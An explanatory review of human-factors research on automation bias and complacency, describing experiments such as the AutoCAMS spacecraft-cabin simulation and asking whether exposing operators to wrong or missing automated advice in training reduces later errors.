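# Training operators to catch wrong or missing automated advice

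## What can go wrong when people work with automated advice?

A decision aid is a system that alerts a person to a problem, diagnoses it or recommends an action, and leaves the decision to the person. Pilots, power-station operators and doctors work with such aids. The advice is usually right, and people generally do better with it. But people who work with a reliable aid tend to check it less, and so miss its mistakes. They may also lose the skill to do the job without it. One remedy is failure exposure, training in which the aid is deliberately made to give wrong advice, silenced or turned off.

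Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, chiefly watching the automation and taking over when it fails. The better the automation works, the less practice the operator gets at taking over, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, examined three technology-dependent fields to see where the ironies persisted. In 1996, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias for the errors people make with automated aids. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on their joint research programme, argued that aids built to reduce human error may instead create new kinds of it.

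### An operator, a cabin and an aid

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment with a simulation that illustrates most of the problem. The operator supervises the life support of a spacecraft cabin, where five subsystems keep oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within their target ranges. The subsystems run by themselves until a valve leaks or blocks, or a sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises a master alarm, displays a diagnosis, and lists steps for controlling the defective subsystem by hand in the meantime and ordering a specific repair. The operator carries out these steps, but the repair, which takes sixty seconds, works only if the diagnosis was right.

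The operator can also click to see tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the past four minutes, though each reading disappears after ten seconds. Verification means using this information to test the aid's advice before acting on it. This takes time that the operator also needs for writing down one parameter every minute and clicking on a symbol that appears at unpredictable moments.

If an oxygen valve leaks and the aid diagnoses a blockage, the advice is wrong, but the screen looks the same as when the advice is right. The operator can discover the error by checking the flow rates before ordering the repair, or by ordering it and finding a minute later that the oxygen is still falling. A false alarm, which signals a fault when there is none, is also wrong advice.

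A missed alarm is harder to discover. If the valve leaks and the aid does not detect it, nothing on the screen changes, so nothing prompts the operator to check. The operator can find the leak only by looking at the readings while the aid indicates that all is well.

If somebody switches the aid off, the operator knows at once, and the open question is whether the operator can still find, diagnose and repair faults by hand. This holds only if the aid is visibly off. If the aid has crashed but its screen looks normal, the operator cannot tell it from an aid with nothing to report, and the problem is again a missed alarm. For this reason, Bainbridge said that automatic systems "should fail obviously". She also pointed out that they often do the reverse. A controller that compensates for a fault can hide it, so that no trend shows until the process is beyond control.

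Spoofed advice is wrong because an adversary, or a trainer imitating one, has falsified or manipulated the aid's input. If someone falsifies the signal from the oxygen sensor, for example, the aid processes it exactly as designed, and the alarm, diagnosis and repair steps all look normal. Ordinary wrong advice looks normal too, but spoofing also threatens the operator's means of checking. An operator who tests the diagnosis against the same falsified reading will find that they agree. Only information that the manipulation has not reached can expose the error, and the operator may not know which information that is. Much of the laboratory work leaves out this difficulty. Bahner and her colleagues gave their participants independent access to the true state of every subsystem, and Skitka told hers that every instrument except the aid was always accurate.

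### The operator's errors and the habits behind them

Operators make a commission error when they follow an aid's wrong advice. In the cabin, this means ordering a repair for a blockage that does not exist. They make an omission error when they fail to notice or act on a problem because the aid did not report it, which in the cabin means letting the oxygen go out of range while the aid shows nothing.

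Experimenters count such errors by different rules, so error rates from two experiments are seldom directly comparable. Bahner and colleagues counted an omission error when the operator had not acknowledged the fault before a parameter crossed the outer limit of its range. In Skitka's flight simulation, a gauge stayed in its red zone for ten seconds, and any response in that time, even pressing the wrong button, counted as noticing.

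People also miss things when they have no aid. They are poor at vigilance, which is sustained attention to rare, unpredictable events over a long period. Drawing on experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. The standard solution is an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. She also doubted that making operators keep a log would help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skitka tested whether omission errors were more than this general weakness by giving people the same events with and without an aid, and those with the aid missed more of them.

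Part of that difference is called automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Researchers have disputed the definition. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, found that most definitions share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than would be optimal, and performs badly as a result. Some researchers hold that complacency can be inferred only after an error. Merritt and her colleagues object that this is close to circular, because it defines the cause partly by its presumed effect. It would also mean that an operator who never checked a reading was not complacent if the aid happened never to fail.

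Researchers can instead measure the checking itself. For each diagnosis in the cabin simulation, Bahner's team listed the readings an operator would need to see to verify it, then scored the share the operator opened, from zero to one. This is a cleaner measure, but somebody still has to decide how much checking is enough. Opening every reading every time is a demanding standard when the aid is nearly always right and other work is waiting. Merritt and colleagues note that shifting attention away from a highly reliable aid may be rational. Low checking is complacency only when an operator checks less than the aid's reliability and the consequences of a mistake warrant.

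Automation bias is using an aid's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. It leads to both commission and omission errors, and it overlaps with complacency but is not identical to it. An operator who orders the recommended repair without opening a single reading shows both automation bias and complacency. If the operator opens every relevant reading and still orders the wrong repair, the cause is not complacency. The operator has either misread the evidence or seen that it contradicts the aid and given the aid more weight. A few participants in the cabin experiment followed a false diagnosis after looking at everything they needed to refute it.

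*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, treats complacency and automation bias as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. On this account, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and automation bias depends on similar processes. The remaining difference matters for training, because a drill that makes people open more readings will not help those who open them and then discount what they find. Policy writing tends to use "automation bias" more loosely. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, a definition that also covers complacency.

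### Compliance, reliance and the threshold for an alarm

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes two ways an operator can trust an aid. Compliance is acting when the aid warns, and reliance is taking no precautions of one's own when it doesn't. Too much compliance produces commission errors, and too much reliance produces omission errors.

It also suggests that experience with false alarms should reduce operators' compliance, while experience with missed alarms should reduce their reliance. If false alarms affected only compliance and missed alarms affected only reliance, a trainer could adjust each kind of trust separately.

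Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge showed a failure in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that was always right. A third group's aid caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's aid missed 32 of the 40 failures. Participants knew in advance which kind of error their aid made. Misses appeared to lower only reliance, while false alarms lowered both reliance and compliance. Even when no alarm was sounding, people whose aid gave false alarms steered worse than those with the perfect aid. This suggests that they were checking the gauge themselves, although their aid never missed a failure and they could have fully trusted its silence. With about eight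 people in each group, and imperfect aids that were wrong on two trials in five, the experiment is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Still, it is evidence against the idea that compliance and reliance are fully independent.

Designers can partly choose whether an aid leans towards false alarms or misses. Signal detection theory, a standard framework for decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes an aid's sensitivity from its criterion. Sensitivity is how well the aid tells a real leak from a harmless fluctuation, and the criterion is how much evidence it needs before it raises an alarm. Lowering the criterion means the aid catches more leaks but gives more false alarms. Raising it has the opposite effect, and neither change improves the aid's sensitivity.

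Sensitivity and criterion also apply to the person who judges the advice. Sensitivity is how well the person tells wrong advice from right, and criterion is how ready the person is to call advice wrong. If a course changes only a trainee's criterion, so that the trainee now rejects half of all diagnoses, the trainee will catch more wrong diagnoses than before but also reject many right ones. Rejecting automated advice that would have improved the decision is called algorithm aversion. To distinguish it from better judgement, evaluators need to count both the errors that trainees catch and the good advice they refuse.

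### What training might change

When the automated aid in the cabin fails, an operator may need to notice the failure, work out what is actually wrong, and then do the job by hand. These are separate abilities. One operator may see that the flow rates do not fit the aid's diagnosis but not know which valve is leaking. Another may identify the leak immediately but then control the oxygen supply so roughly that the oxygen level swings above and below its target.

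Bainbridge described the problems operators can face in a return to manual, when they take over a task by hand after automation has been doing it. One is skill decay, the loss of a learned skill through lack of use, which practice may reverse. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new setting with few, smooth actions, but after a long spell of monitoring the same person may overshoot and correct repeatedly, unable to tell whether the fault or their own handling is causing the oscillation. The knowledge needed to diagnose faults fades too, and she argued that it develops only through use and feedback. The operator may also lack a current picture of the plant, which practice cannot supply. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to take over in seconds cannot do that.

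Different exercises therefore train different skills. With the aid off, trainees practise finding and repairing faults on their own, but not noticing that an aid is wrong, because they can see from the start that it is off. A false diagnosis gives them practice in checking the aid's advice. To catch a missed alarm, they have to keep looking at the readings when nothing seems to be happening, and with spoofed advice they have to judge which source to believe.

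Experiencing failures is also different from being warned about them. To separate the two in the cabin experiment, the experimenters told all participants that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then worked perfectly throughout training for half of them, but failed to report two of the ten faults for the rest. A trainee who overlooks a fault the aid missed learns only that no alarm means no fault, so the experimenters had everyone record each fault they found and gave feedback after each of the three twenty-minute training units.

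A warning may not be enough. Skitka's participants knew that their aid was fallible, and even thought it less reliable than it was, yet on average they followed nearly four of its six wrong directives. The 2010 review goes further and holds that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. If that is true of every kind of training, failure exposure would do little to prevent commission errors. The case for it depends on whether experiencing a failure teaches people something that hearing about it does not.

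After training ends, some organisations may want to keep testing operators with planted errors, which are known errors that a supervisor inserts into real work to test or maintain attention. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise the rate of computer failure artificially, because the operator would then stop trusting the system, although she saw the appeal of giving a bored operator more to detect. She cited an experiment in which operators performed worse with computer assistance than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

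## Why do people miss errors in advice that is usually right?

When an aid is usually right, the operator has to watch for rare errors through long periods in which nothing is wrong, often while doing other work. Both the long periods and the other work make errors easier to miss, as does a run of correct recommendations, which makes checking seem unnecessary.

### Long watches and rare errors

People become less vigilant the longer they keep watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Mackworth, whose work Bainbridge drew on, had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews later studies that found the same decline. It also cites an analysis of aviation incident reports in which 77% of the incidents that suggested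 over-reliance on automation also involved a probable failure of vigilance. The analysts judged the crews' attention from written accounts, so the figure is better evidence that the problem occurs in real cockpits than of how often it occurs.

Researchers disagree about why attention declines. Some argue that monitoring is stressful and mentally demanding, so the observer tires. Others argue that it gives the observer too little to do. Young and Stanton (2002), in *Attention and automation*, propose that a person's attentional capacity shrinks when the workload falls, which would leave an underloaded operator with less attention to give when something happens. Gouraud and colleagues emphasise mind wandering, or thinking about things unrelated to the task. They describe a simulator study in which pilots who did not interact with the system let their minds wander more at higher levels of automation,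 when they could have been planning the rest of the flight. Shorter watches should help tired operators, but underloaded operators may need more to do. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary on research in psychology and neuroscience, argues that perfect vigilance is impossible for anyone, which would rule out a complete remedy.

The vigilance decrement matters most for missed alarms, because nothing brings the operator's attention back to the panel.

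People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and this can happen at any point in a watch. Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues have studied this pattern, known as the prevalence effect, in visual search, including searches of luggage X-rays for weapons. Gouraud and colleagues cite a similar result from a test of sustained attention, in which people detected a signal more reliably the more often it appeared.

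Part of this effect can be sensible. Suppose an operator sees a flow reading that is twenty times as likely when the aid's diagnosis is wrong as when it is right. If 5% of diagnoses are wrong, the reading raises the chance that this one is wrong to about 51%. If only 1% are wrong, the same reading raises it to about 17%. An operator who regards the two possible mistakes as equally bad should reject the diagnosis in the first case and accept it in the second. The operator's sensitivity is the same in both cases, but the criterion for rejecting a diagnosis is stricter in the second. Training with frequent errors may therefore mainly change the trainee's criterion.

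This reasoning applies only when the evidence is ambiguous, so it cannot explain why someone would accept a diagnosis that the readings clearly contradict. Even then, the operator should need less evidence to reject a diagnosis if missing an error would do far more harm than rejecting good advice.

### Competing tasks

An Eastern Airlines L-1011 crashed in clear weather while its crew was concentrating on a light in the cockpit. As Gouraud and colleagues recount, the crew did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending, although this information was available to them.

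Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, produced a milder version of this in the laboratory. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system corrected most malfunctions, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed. The share it caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group were detecting far fewer of the automation's failures than people in the variable group. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of whether reliability was constant or variable.

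*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the procedure in more detail, for an experiment with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The automation caught 14 of them at high reliability and nine at low reliability. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press the right key. After the fourth block, participants whose automation varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of these failures, while those whose automation had constant reliability continued to catch few. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last two of the twelve blocks. The constant-reliability group then improved but still did not reach the other group's level.

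The rarity of failures does not explain this result well. Averaged over time, the two groups had about the same number of failures to catch. Within the constant-reliability group, people who had seven failures in each block did not do significantly better than people who had two. With only 24 participants spread over these conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of rarity. Even so, whether reliability changed seems to have mattered more than how high it was. The experimenters had predicted this because they thought people form an early opinion of a system that behaves consistently and then stop re-examining it.

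People did well when monitoring was their only task. If too little work always shrank attention, they should have done worst when they had only the gauges to watch. But in the simulation that the 1992 report describes, a malfunction occurred about every 40 seconds, so nobody had to wait long for something to happen. Young and Stanton's theory could still hold for quieter work.

### How correct advice reduces checking

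Competing tasks give people a reason to look away from an aid, and correct advice gives them evidence that this is safe. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe this as a feedback loop. Each time the aid gives correct advice, the operator trusts it a little more and checks the next recommendation a little less. Because the aid is reliable, the shorter check usually saves effort without apparent harm, which encourages a still shorter check next time. When the operator discovers an error, an opposing loop starts, in which trust falls and checking increases. A single failure has a much stronger effect than a single success, but a reliable aid seldom fails.

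The loop is most dangerous when errors are slow to appear. In the cabin simulation, the operator learns within about a minute that a repair was the wrong one. In other work, a mistake may stay hidden for months, and an operator who has not checked the bad advice will count it as another success and trust the system more.

This may be why *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. More practice with a reliable aid mostly exposes people to more correct recommendations. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) uses a computer model of learning to reproduce several of the main findings, including the basic complacency effect and the different effects of constant and variable reliability. Ordinary learning may therefore be enough to make people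 complacent, although a model can reproduce known results without learning the way people do.

### Eighteen correct diagnoses and a wrong one

Manzey and colleagues used AutoCAMS, the spacecraft cabin simulation described earlier, to see how people respond when a reliable aid fails for the first time. They first taught 56 engineering students to diagnose and repair faults in the oxygen and nitrogen systems by hand. All of the students passed a test on this material. On a second day, the experimenters randomly divided them into four groups of 14.

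One group worked without an aid throughout. An alarm alerted them to a fault, but they had to find the cause themselves. The other groups had aids that gave identical diagnoses but did different amounts of the remaining work. With a diagnosis-only aid, the operator planned and carried out the response. An advisory aid also listed the necessary actions. A full aid carried out the actions once the operator had confirmed the diagnosis and plan. The experimenters told the students that their aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

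The experiment had five blocks of 40 minutes, with six ordinary faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first block, which provided a baseline. The aids were on for the next three blocks and off again for the last. While on, they diagnosed all 18 ordinary faults correctly, but they misdiagnosed an additional fault at the end of the fourth block.

Until then, the aids had clearly helped. In the first block, the groups diagnosed between 81% and 87% of faults correctly at the first attempt. Over the three blocks with aids, the aided groups diagnosed about 100% correctly, while the unaided group averaged 91%. Students with aids also found faults faster and reported a lower workload. The full aid helped most. With it, oxygen was outside its target range for an average of 103 seconds, compared with 138 seconds with the advisory aid and 143 with the diagnosis-only aid.

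The experimenters measured checking with two verification scores. The strict score, like the one Bahner's team used, counted only the necessary checks, and the broader score also counted useful but inessential readings. The simplest faults required two readings, and harder ones required three or four. The hardest required two readings and two control actions, because the student could distinguish between the possible causes only by seeing how the system responded.

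As the blocks went on, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but unnecessary. They still completed about 93.5% of the necessary checks, so they had mostly learned to check more efficiently. The feedback loop between trust and checking had affected only the checks they could safely drop. Students did skip more when checking took more effort, and the strict score averaged 97.6% for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, students with the full aid checked least, usually because they opened the readings but left out the control actions.

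The students were careful by these scores, yet 18 of the 42 who had an aid followed it when it gave the wrong diagnosis. The fault was not unusually difficult, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed it correctly. Six students followed the wrong diagnosis with the diagnosis-only aid, seven with the advisory aid and five with the full aid. The groups were so small that the experiment could have detected only a very large difference between the aids.

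Seven of the 18 had not completed the necessary checks. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but still ordered the repair. To find out why, Manzey and colleagues compared how long students spent on each reading. While the aids were right, students who later caught the error spent about as long as those who later missed it. When the diagnosis was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down sharply, while those who missed it continued at their usual pace, as if the readings were normal.

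Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". They compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in front of them because their attention is elsewhere. The students kept performing the check they had learned, but no longer paid attention to what it showed. If they had noticed the contradiction and decided to trust the aid anyway, they would probably have hesitated over the conflicting readings. They are also unlikely to have misunderstood the readings, since they were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis.

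Time is only indirect evidence of attention. Someone who expected a normal flow rate and misread a low one as normal would not have slowed down either. The experimenters did not consider the result conclusive, and in a second experiment they questioned people immediately after their decision. Of the five who had followed a wrong diagnosis after a complete check, four could not correctly report what they had seen. The sample is small, but the result supports the idea that they had not taken in the readings.

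It also exposes a weakness in the verification score, which doesn't measure whether people take in the readings they open. A trainer who assessed these students by the readings they opened would have passed all 11. To find out whether a trainee has checked a diagnosis, the trainer also has to ask what the readings were and whether they fit the diagnosis.

The students probably hadn't forgotten how to diagnose faults, because in the last block, with the aids off again, they were about as accurate as in the first block, and faster. The type of aid did have a weak effect on another skill, controlling the oxygen by hand. Students who had used the diagnosis-only or advisory aid had become better at it, while students who had used the full aid, which had controlled the oxygen for them for two hours, had become slightly worse.

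### When is a check worth its cost?

Because checking takes time from other work, it pays on average only if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check will find the error, L is the loss if nobody finds it, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes two minutes and finds 80% of errors, and an undetected error costs 100 minutes. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.8 minutes, which is less than it costs. If 5% are wrong, it saves four minutes and is worth doing. The break-even point is c / (d × L), which here is 2.5%.

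Checking even a very reliable aid can be worthwhile when errors are serious. If an undetected error wastes 1,000 minutes instead of 100, a two-minute check saves a net eight minutes on average, even when only 1% of recommendations are wrong. Inattention makes checking less worthwhile. If an undetected error wastes 100 minutes and 5% of recommendations are wrong, an inattentive operator who finds only 20% of errors spends two minutes on each check to save an average of one. That operator would do better to skip the check or do it attentively.

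In practice, operators have to estimate p from experience. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next recommendation will be wrong after n consecutive correct ones is 1/(n + 2). After the 18 correct diagnoses in the AutoCAMS experiment, this is 5%, so with the figures above the operator should still check. After 39, it falls below 2.5%, and checking is no longer worthwhile. Checking less after a long run of correct advice can therefore be reasonable, provided that any errors would have come to light. The rule also assumes that the aid will keep working as it has, which may not be true after a software update or for a new kind of case.

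An operator who skips only the checks that are not worth making will still miss some errors. So the engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers should judge complacency against an optimal pattern of sampling, which they called "eutactic", rather than by whether the operator missed something. Manzey and colleagues based their list of necessary readings on this idea. In terms of the calculation, operators are complacent if they skip checks that would have been worth making.

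By that standard, it is debatable whether the people in the flight simulation were complacent. In the 1992 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, but also to supervise the automation. The instructions therefore partly encouraged participants to neglect the gauges. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns costs to different ways of dividing attention, and finds that the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. When applied to data from earlier research, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others. But their efficiency improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have reduced it.

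However, in the 1992 experiment, people whose automation varied in reliability had the same instructions and caught many more failures without steering significantly worse. The people whose automation had constant reliability could probably have paid more attention to the gauges with little harm to their other work. If so, they were checking too little, even if their instructions and experience made this understandable.

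As AI advice becomes more accurate, p falls and checking saves time in fewer cases, so more errors can go undetected. If an aid is right 95% of the time, 1,000 recommendations contain 50 errors. Under the same assumptions as before, checking saves time overall, so the operator checks every recommendation, finds 40 errors and misses ten. The checks take 2,000 minutes and the missed errors waste another 1,000, for a total of 3,000 minutes. If a better aid is right 98% of the time, checking no longer saves time, so the operator stops and misses all 20 errors. The total falls to 2,000 minutes, but twice as many errors go undetected.

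If only time matters, this is an improvement. It is harder to accept if some errors could injure someone, because an average loss of 100 minutes may then badly understate the potential harm. An operator who no longer checks also gets less practice at recognising errors.

An aid's errors may be concentrated in certain cases, so an operator may be able to check those and skip the rest. Suppose nine of the better aid's 20 errors occur in 900 routine cases and the other 11 in 100 unfamiliar ones. Checking only the unfamiliar cases takes 200 minutes and finds about nine errors, which reduces the total time spent on checks and missed errors to about 1,320 minutes. But the operator has to recognise which cases are unfamiliar to the aid, and a case that looks routine to a person may not be routine for the aid.

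Spoofed advice makes the calculation even less reliable. An aid's past error rate measures how often it goes wrong by accident. An adversary who knows that operators check only unfamiliar cases can falsify the advice in a case that looks routine, and can choose one where the loss will be large.

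## Does meeting wrong advice in training prevent errors later?

Exposing operators to the aid's failures in training lets them discover that it can be wrong before a mistake does any harm. A fair test compares people who have experienced a failure with people who have only been told that failures happen, then counts how many in each group follow wrong advice.

Two experiments with the cabin simulation come close to testing whether meeting failures in training prevents later errors. In one, participants met the failures during training, but there were too few participants to reveal much about later errors. The other had enough participants to show a difference in errors, but the failure came at the start of the working session instead of during training.

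### False diagnoses during training

The Berlin laboratory that ran the cabin experiments began with a study of 24 people. Bahner and colleagues report that some of them received false diagnoses from the aid during training, while a comparison group was told only that the aid might fail. In the test that followed, the people who had received false diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the comparison group, though probably not as thoroughly as they should have. They did not look at the readings more often while the aid was showing no fault.

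It is much less certain that the better checking reduced errors. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of the participants followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, which is five people out of 24. If the two groups were equal in size, the difference between them would have been statistically significant only if all five errors had come from the same group. A split of four to one or more uneven would occur by chance nearly one time in three.

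The people who followed the wrong diagnosis had generally checked less than the others, so more checking would plausibly have prevented some of their errors. But people who check little may also be less careful in other ways, which training them to open more readings might not change. The experiment is good evidence that automation failures in training can improve checking soon afterwards, but weak evidence on whether they reduce errors.

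### A failure at the start of the session

Manzey and colleagues ran the larger experiment, with 88 engineering students. All used the full aid, which carries out the repair once the operator has confirmed the diagnosis. The students first spent about four hours learning to diagnose and manage seven kinds of fault by hand. On another day, they had to pass a 45-minute test before they could continue.

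*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, is an earlier report of the same experiment. According to this report, the experimenters told all the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them always to cross-check its diagnoses before confirming them. During a short practice run, every diagnosis was correct.

The experimenters then randomly divided the students into four groups of 22. The aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session for two of the groups but not for the other two, so the experiment compared a warning alone with the same warning plus one failure. After either five or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave every student a wrong one, and the session stopped as soon as the student had accepted or rejected it. The students all expected five half-hour blocks, so they couldn't tell that the session was about to end.

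These are the numbers of students who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end:

| Correct diagnoses beforehand | Warning only | Warning and an early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

Overall, 20% of students who received only a warning followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who also experienced an early failure. On the test Manzey and colleagues used, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time. On an exact test, which suits small counts better, the figure is just under 5%. If one more student in the early-failure group had followed the wrong diagnosis, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold on both tests. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The best estimate is a reduction of 16 percentage points, but the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about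 3 points to 29.

Almost all of the difference comes from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups differed by a single student, which is no real evidence of a benefit. The gap narrowed partly because students with only a warning made fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. If correct advice gradually makes people careless, they should have made more. Chance probably explains that drop, and it may explain much of the narrowing too. The longer sessions lasted about two hours, and with 22 students in each group, the results fit a benefit that fades within that time about as well as one that lasts.

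A failure early in a working session might also have more influence than one halfway through a course. The aid began the session with a wrong diagnosis, and Parasuraman and colleagues suspected in their flight simulation experiments that first impressions may matter.

The students also had no particular reason to think that anyone had arranged the failure. A trainee who meets a wrong diagnosis in a course knows that the trainer may have planted it, and may come to expect wrong diagnoses in the course but not on the job. But a course can include several kinds of failure and explain each one afterwards, which might make it more effective than a single unexplained error. The experiment with 88 students cannot show which of these differences matters more.

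### What a single failure changed

One failure is useful evidence about an aid, and it remains useful for some time. The last section used Laplace's rule of succession for an unbroken run of correct advice. In its general form, the rule puts the chance that the next recommendation will be wrong at

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of recommendations so far and k is the number that were wrong. A student who has seen five correct diagnoses and no wrong ones should therefore expect an error 14% of the time. With one earlier failure, the figure is 25%. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two estimates are about 5% and 9%. The student who met a failure still has more reason to check, but the difference shrinks as correct diagnoses accumulate.

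Manzey and colleagues asked the students to rate their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end, and compared the two groups that worked through all four blocks. In rough outline, trust among students with only a warning rose over the first three blocks, then fell sharply after the wrong diagnosis at the end, to slightly below where it had started. Among those who had experienced an early failure, trust fell at once and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It then recovered slowly but never reached the level of the other group. The second failure lowered it again, though by less than the first.

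The students' checking did not follow their trust in the aid. While the aid was right, students who had met an early failure completed 97.4% of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0% for those who had only been warned, and neither figure changed significantly over the four blocks. If each diagnosis took three checks, students who had only been warned would skip one check in about every four diagnoses, and those who had met a failure would skip one in about every 13. Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure has a more lasting effect on what people do than on how much they say they trust the aid. Trainers should therefore measure checking directly, because a questionnaire about trust could overstate or understate how much trainees check.

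Manzey and colleagues also argue that the better checking made the students less likely to follow wrong advice, but their figures give this only weak support. They compared checking in the two groups that received 20 correct diagnoses, where three students in one group and two in the other followed the wrong one. Checking differed clearly between these groups, but there was almost no difference in errors. Errors did differ clearly after five correct diagnoses, but the published comparison of checking leaves those groups out.

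More checking might also do little to reduce errors because of the "looking but not seeing" described earlier. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped at least one necessary check, and four had made all the checks without taking in the readings. Three of those four said afterwards that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right. It had actually been much lower. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not give a clear reason for following it anyway.

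By contrast, 73 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis could recall everything they had checked. Memory may explain some of this difference, because someone who spots a contradiction has a good reason to remember it. Still, three students "remembered" a normal reading that never appeared on the screen, which suggests they saw what they expected to see.

Failure exposure could therefore reduce errors by making people open more readings or pay more attention to the ones they open. Of these, the experiment measured only the number of readings separately for each group. It also timed how long students took to accept or reject a diagnosis, and found no significant difference between groups while the aid was right. The more complete checks apparently took little extra time, but this does not show how attentive the students were, because attentive students in the laboratory's earlier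 experiment slowed down only when the readings contradicted the aid.

The possible benefit also depends on how well people check without the training. In this simulation, the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis the first time they met one has varied widely:

- 20% of the students with only a warning in this experiment;
- 43% of the students with an aid in the laboratory's earlier experiment;
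- 74% of the participants in the experiment in which Bahner and colleagues trained some people with missed alarms.

In the last of these, people completed only about 60% of the necessary checks, so training would have had much more to improve. The students in the larger experiment were already completing more than 90% after a warning. They had passed a demanding test of their diagnostic skills and knew they were in an experiment. People in ordinary jobs may complete fewer checks to begin with, which would leave more room for failure exposure to help. They may also have less time, in which case seeing a failure might persuade them that they should check, but they still might not have time to do it.

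### A week between training and test

The students in the larger cabin experiment encountered their second wrong diagnosis no more than about two hours after the first. Another process-control experiment tested people a week after training, and its results are less encouraging. Forty-five people each trained for three and a half hours with one of three versions of an automated repair system. One version was always right, another detected faults but misdiagnosed them, and the third failed to detect them. In the test, everyone worked for three hours with a system that produced both kinds of failure.

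The different kinds of training produced different levels of trust in the system, but these differences disappeared during the test. People who had trained with faults that the system missed showed very strong automation bias when it gave a wrong diagnosis. So experiencing some kind of system failure in training was not enough to prevent this bias.

All the participants made far more errors from automation bias when the system misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. This suggests that wrong diagnoses deserve particular attention in training. But the main findings did not include a clear advantage for people who had trained with wrong diagnoses over people who had trained with a perfect system. If the groups were equal in size, each had only 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Three hours of new failures may also have given everyone so much experience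 that the earlier training no longer made much difference.

This experiment is closer to real training than the one with 88 students, because people met the failures in a separate course and had time to forget them. It gives no strong reason to think that the benefit found within a single session would last a week.

### Telling people to check

Exposing operators to failures takes time and usually a simulator, so it matters how much instructions alone can achieve. Skitka tested several kinds of instruction with 144 students, using the flight simulation in which an aid announces events and recommends responses. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 in pairs. During four simulated flights, the aid failed to report six events and gave six wrong directives.

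As in Skitka's other experiment, the students knew that only the aid could be wrong. The experimenters told one group that they could verify the aid's directives and another that they must. A third group also had to verify every directive, but the experimenters told them that people tend to over-rely on decision aids, described omission and commission errors, and explained how to avoid them by checking directives and watching the instruments even when the aid was silent.

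Students told they could verify the directives followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told they must verify them followed an average of 3.31, and those who also received the explanation followed 2.59. Together, the order to verify and the explanation reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions.

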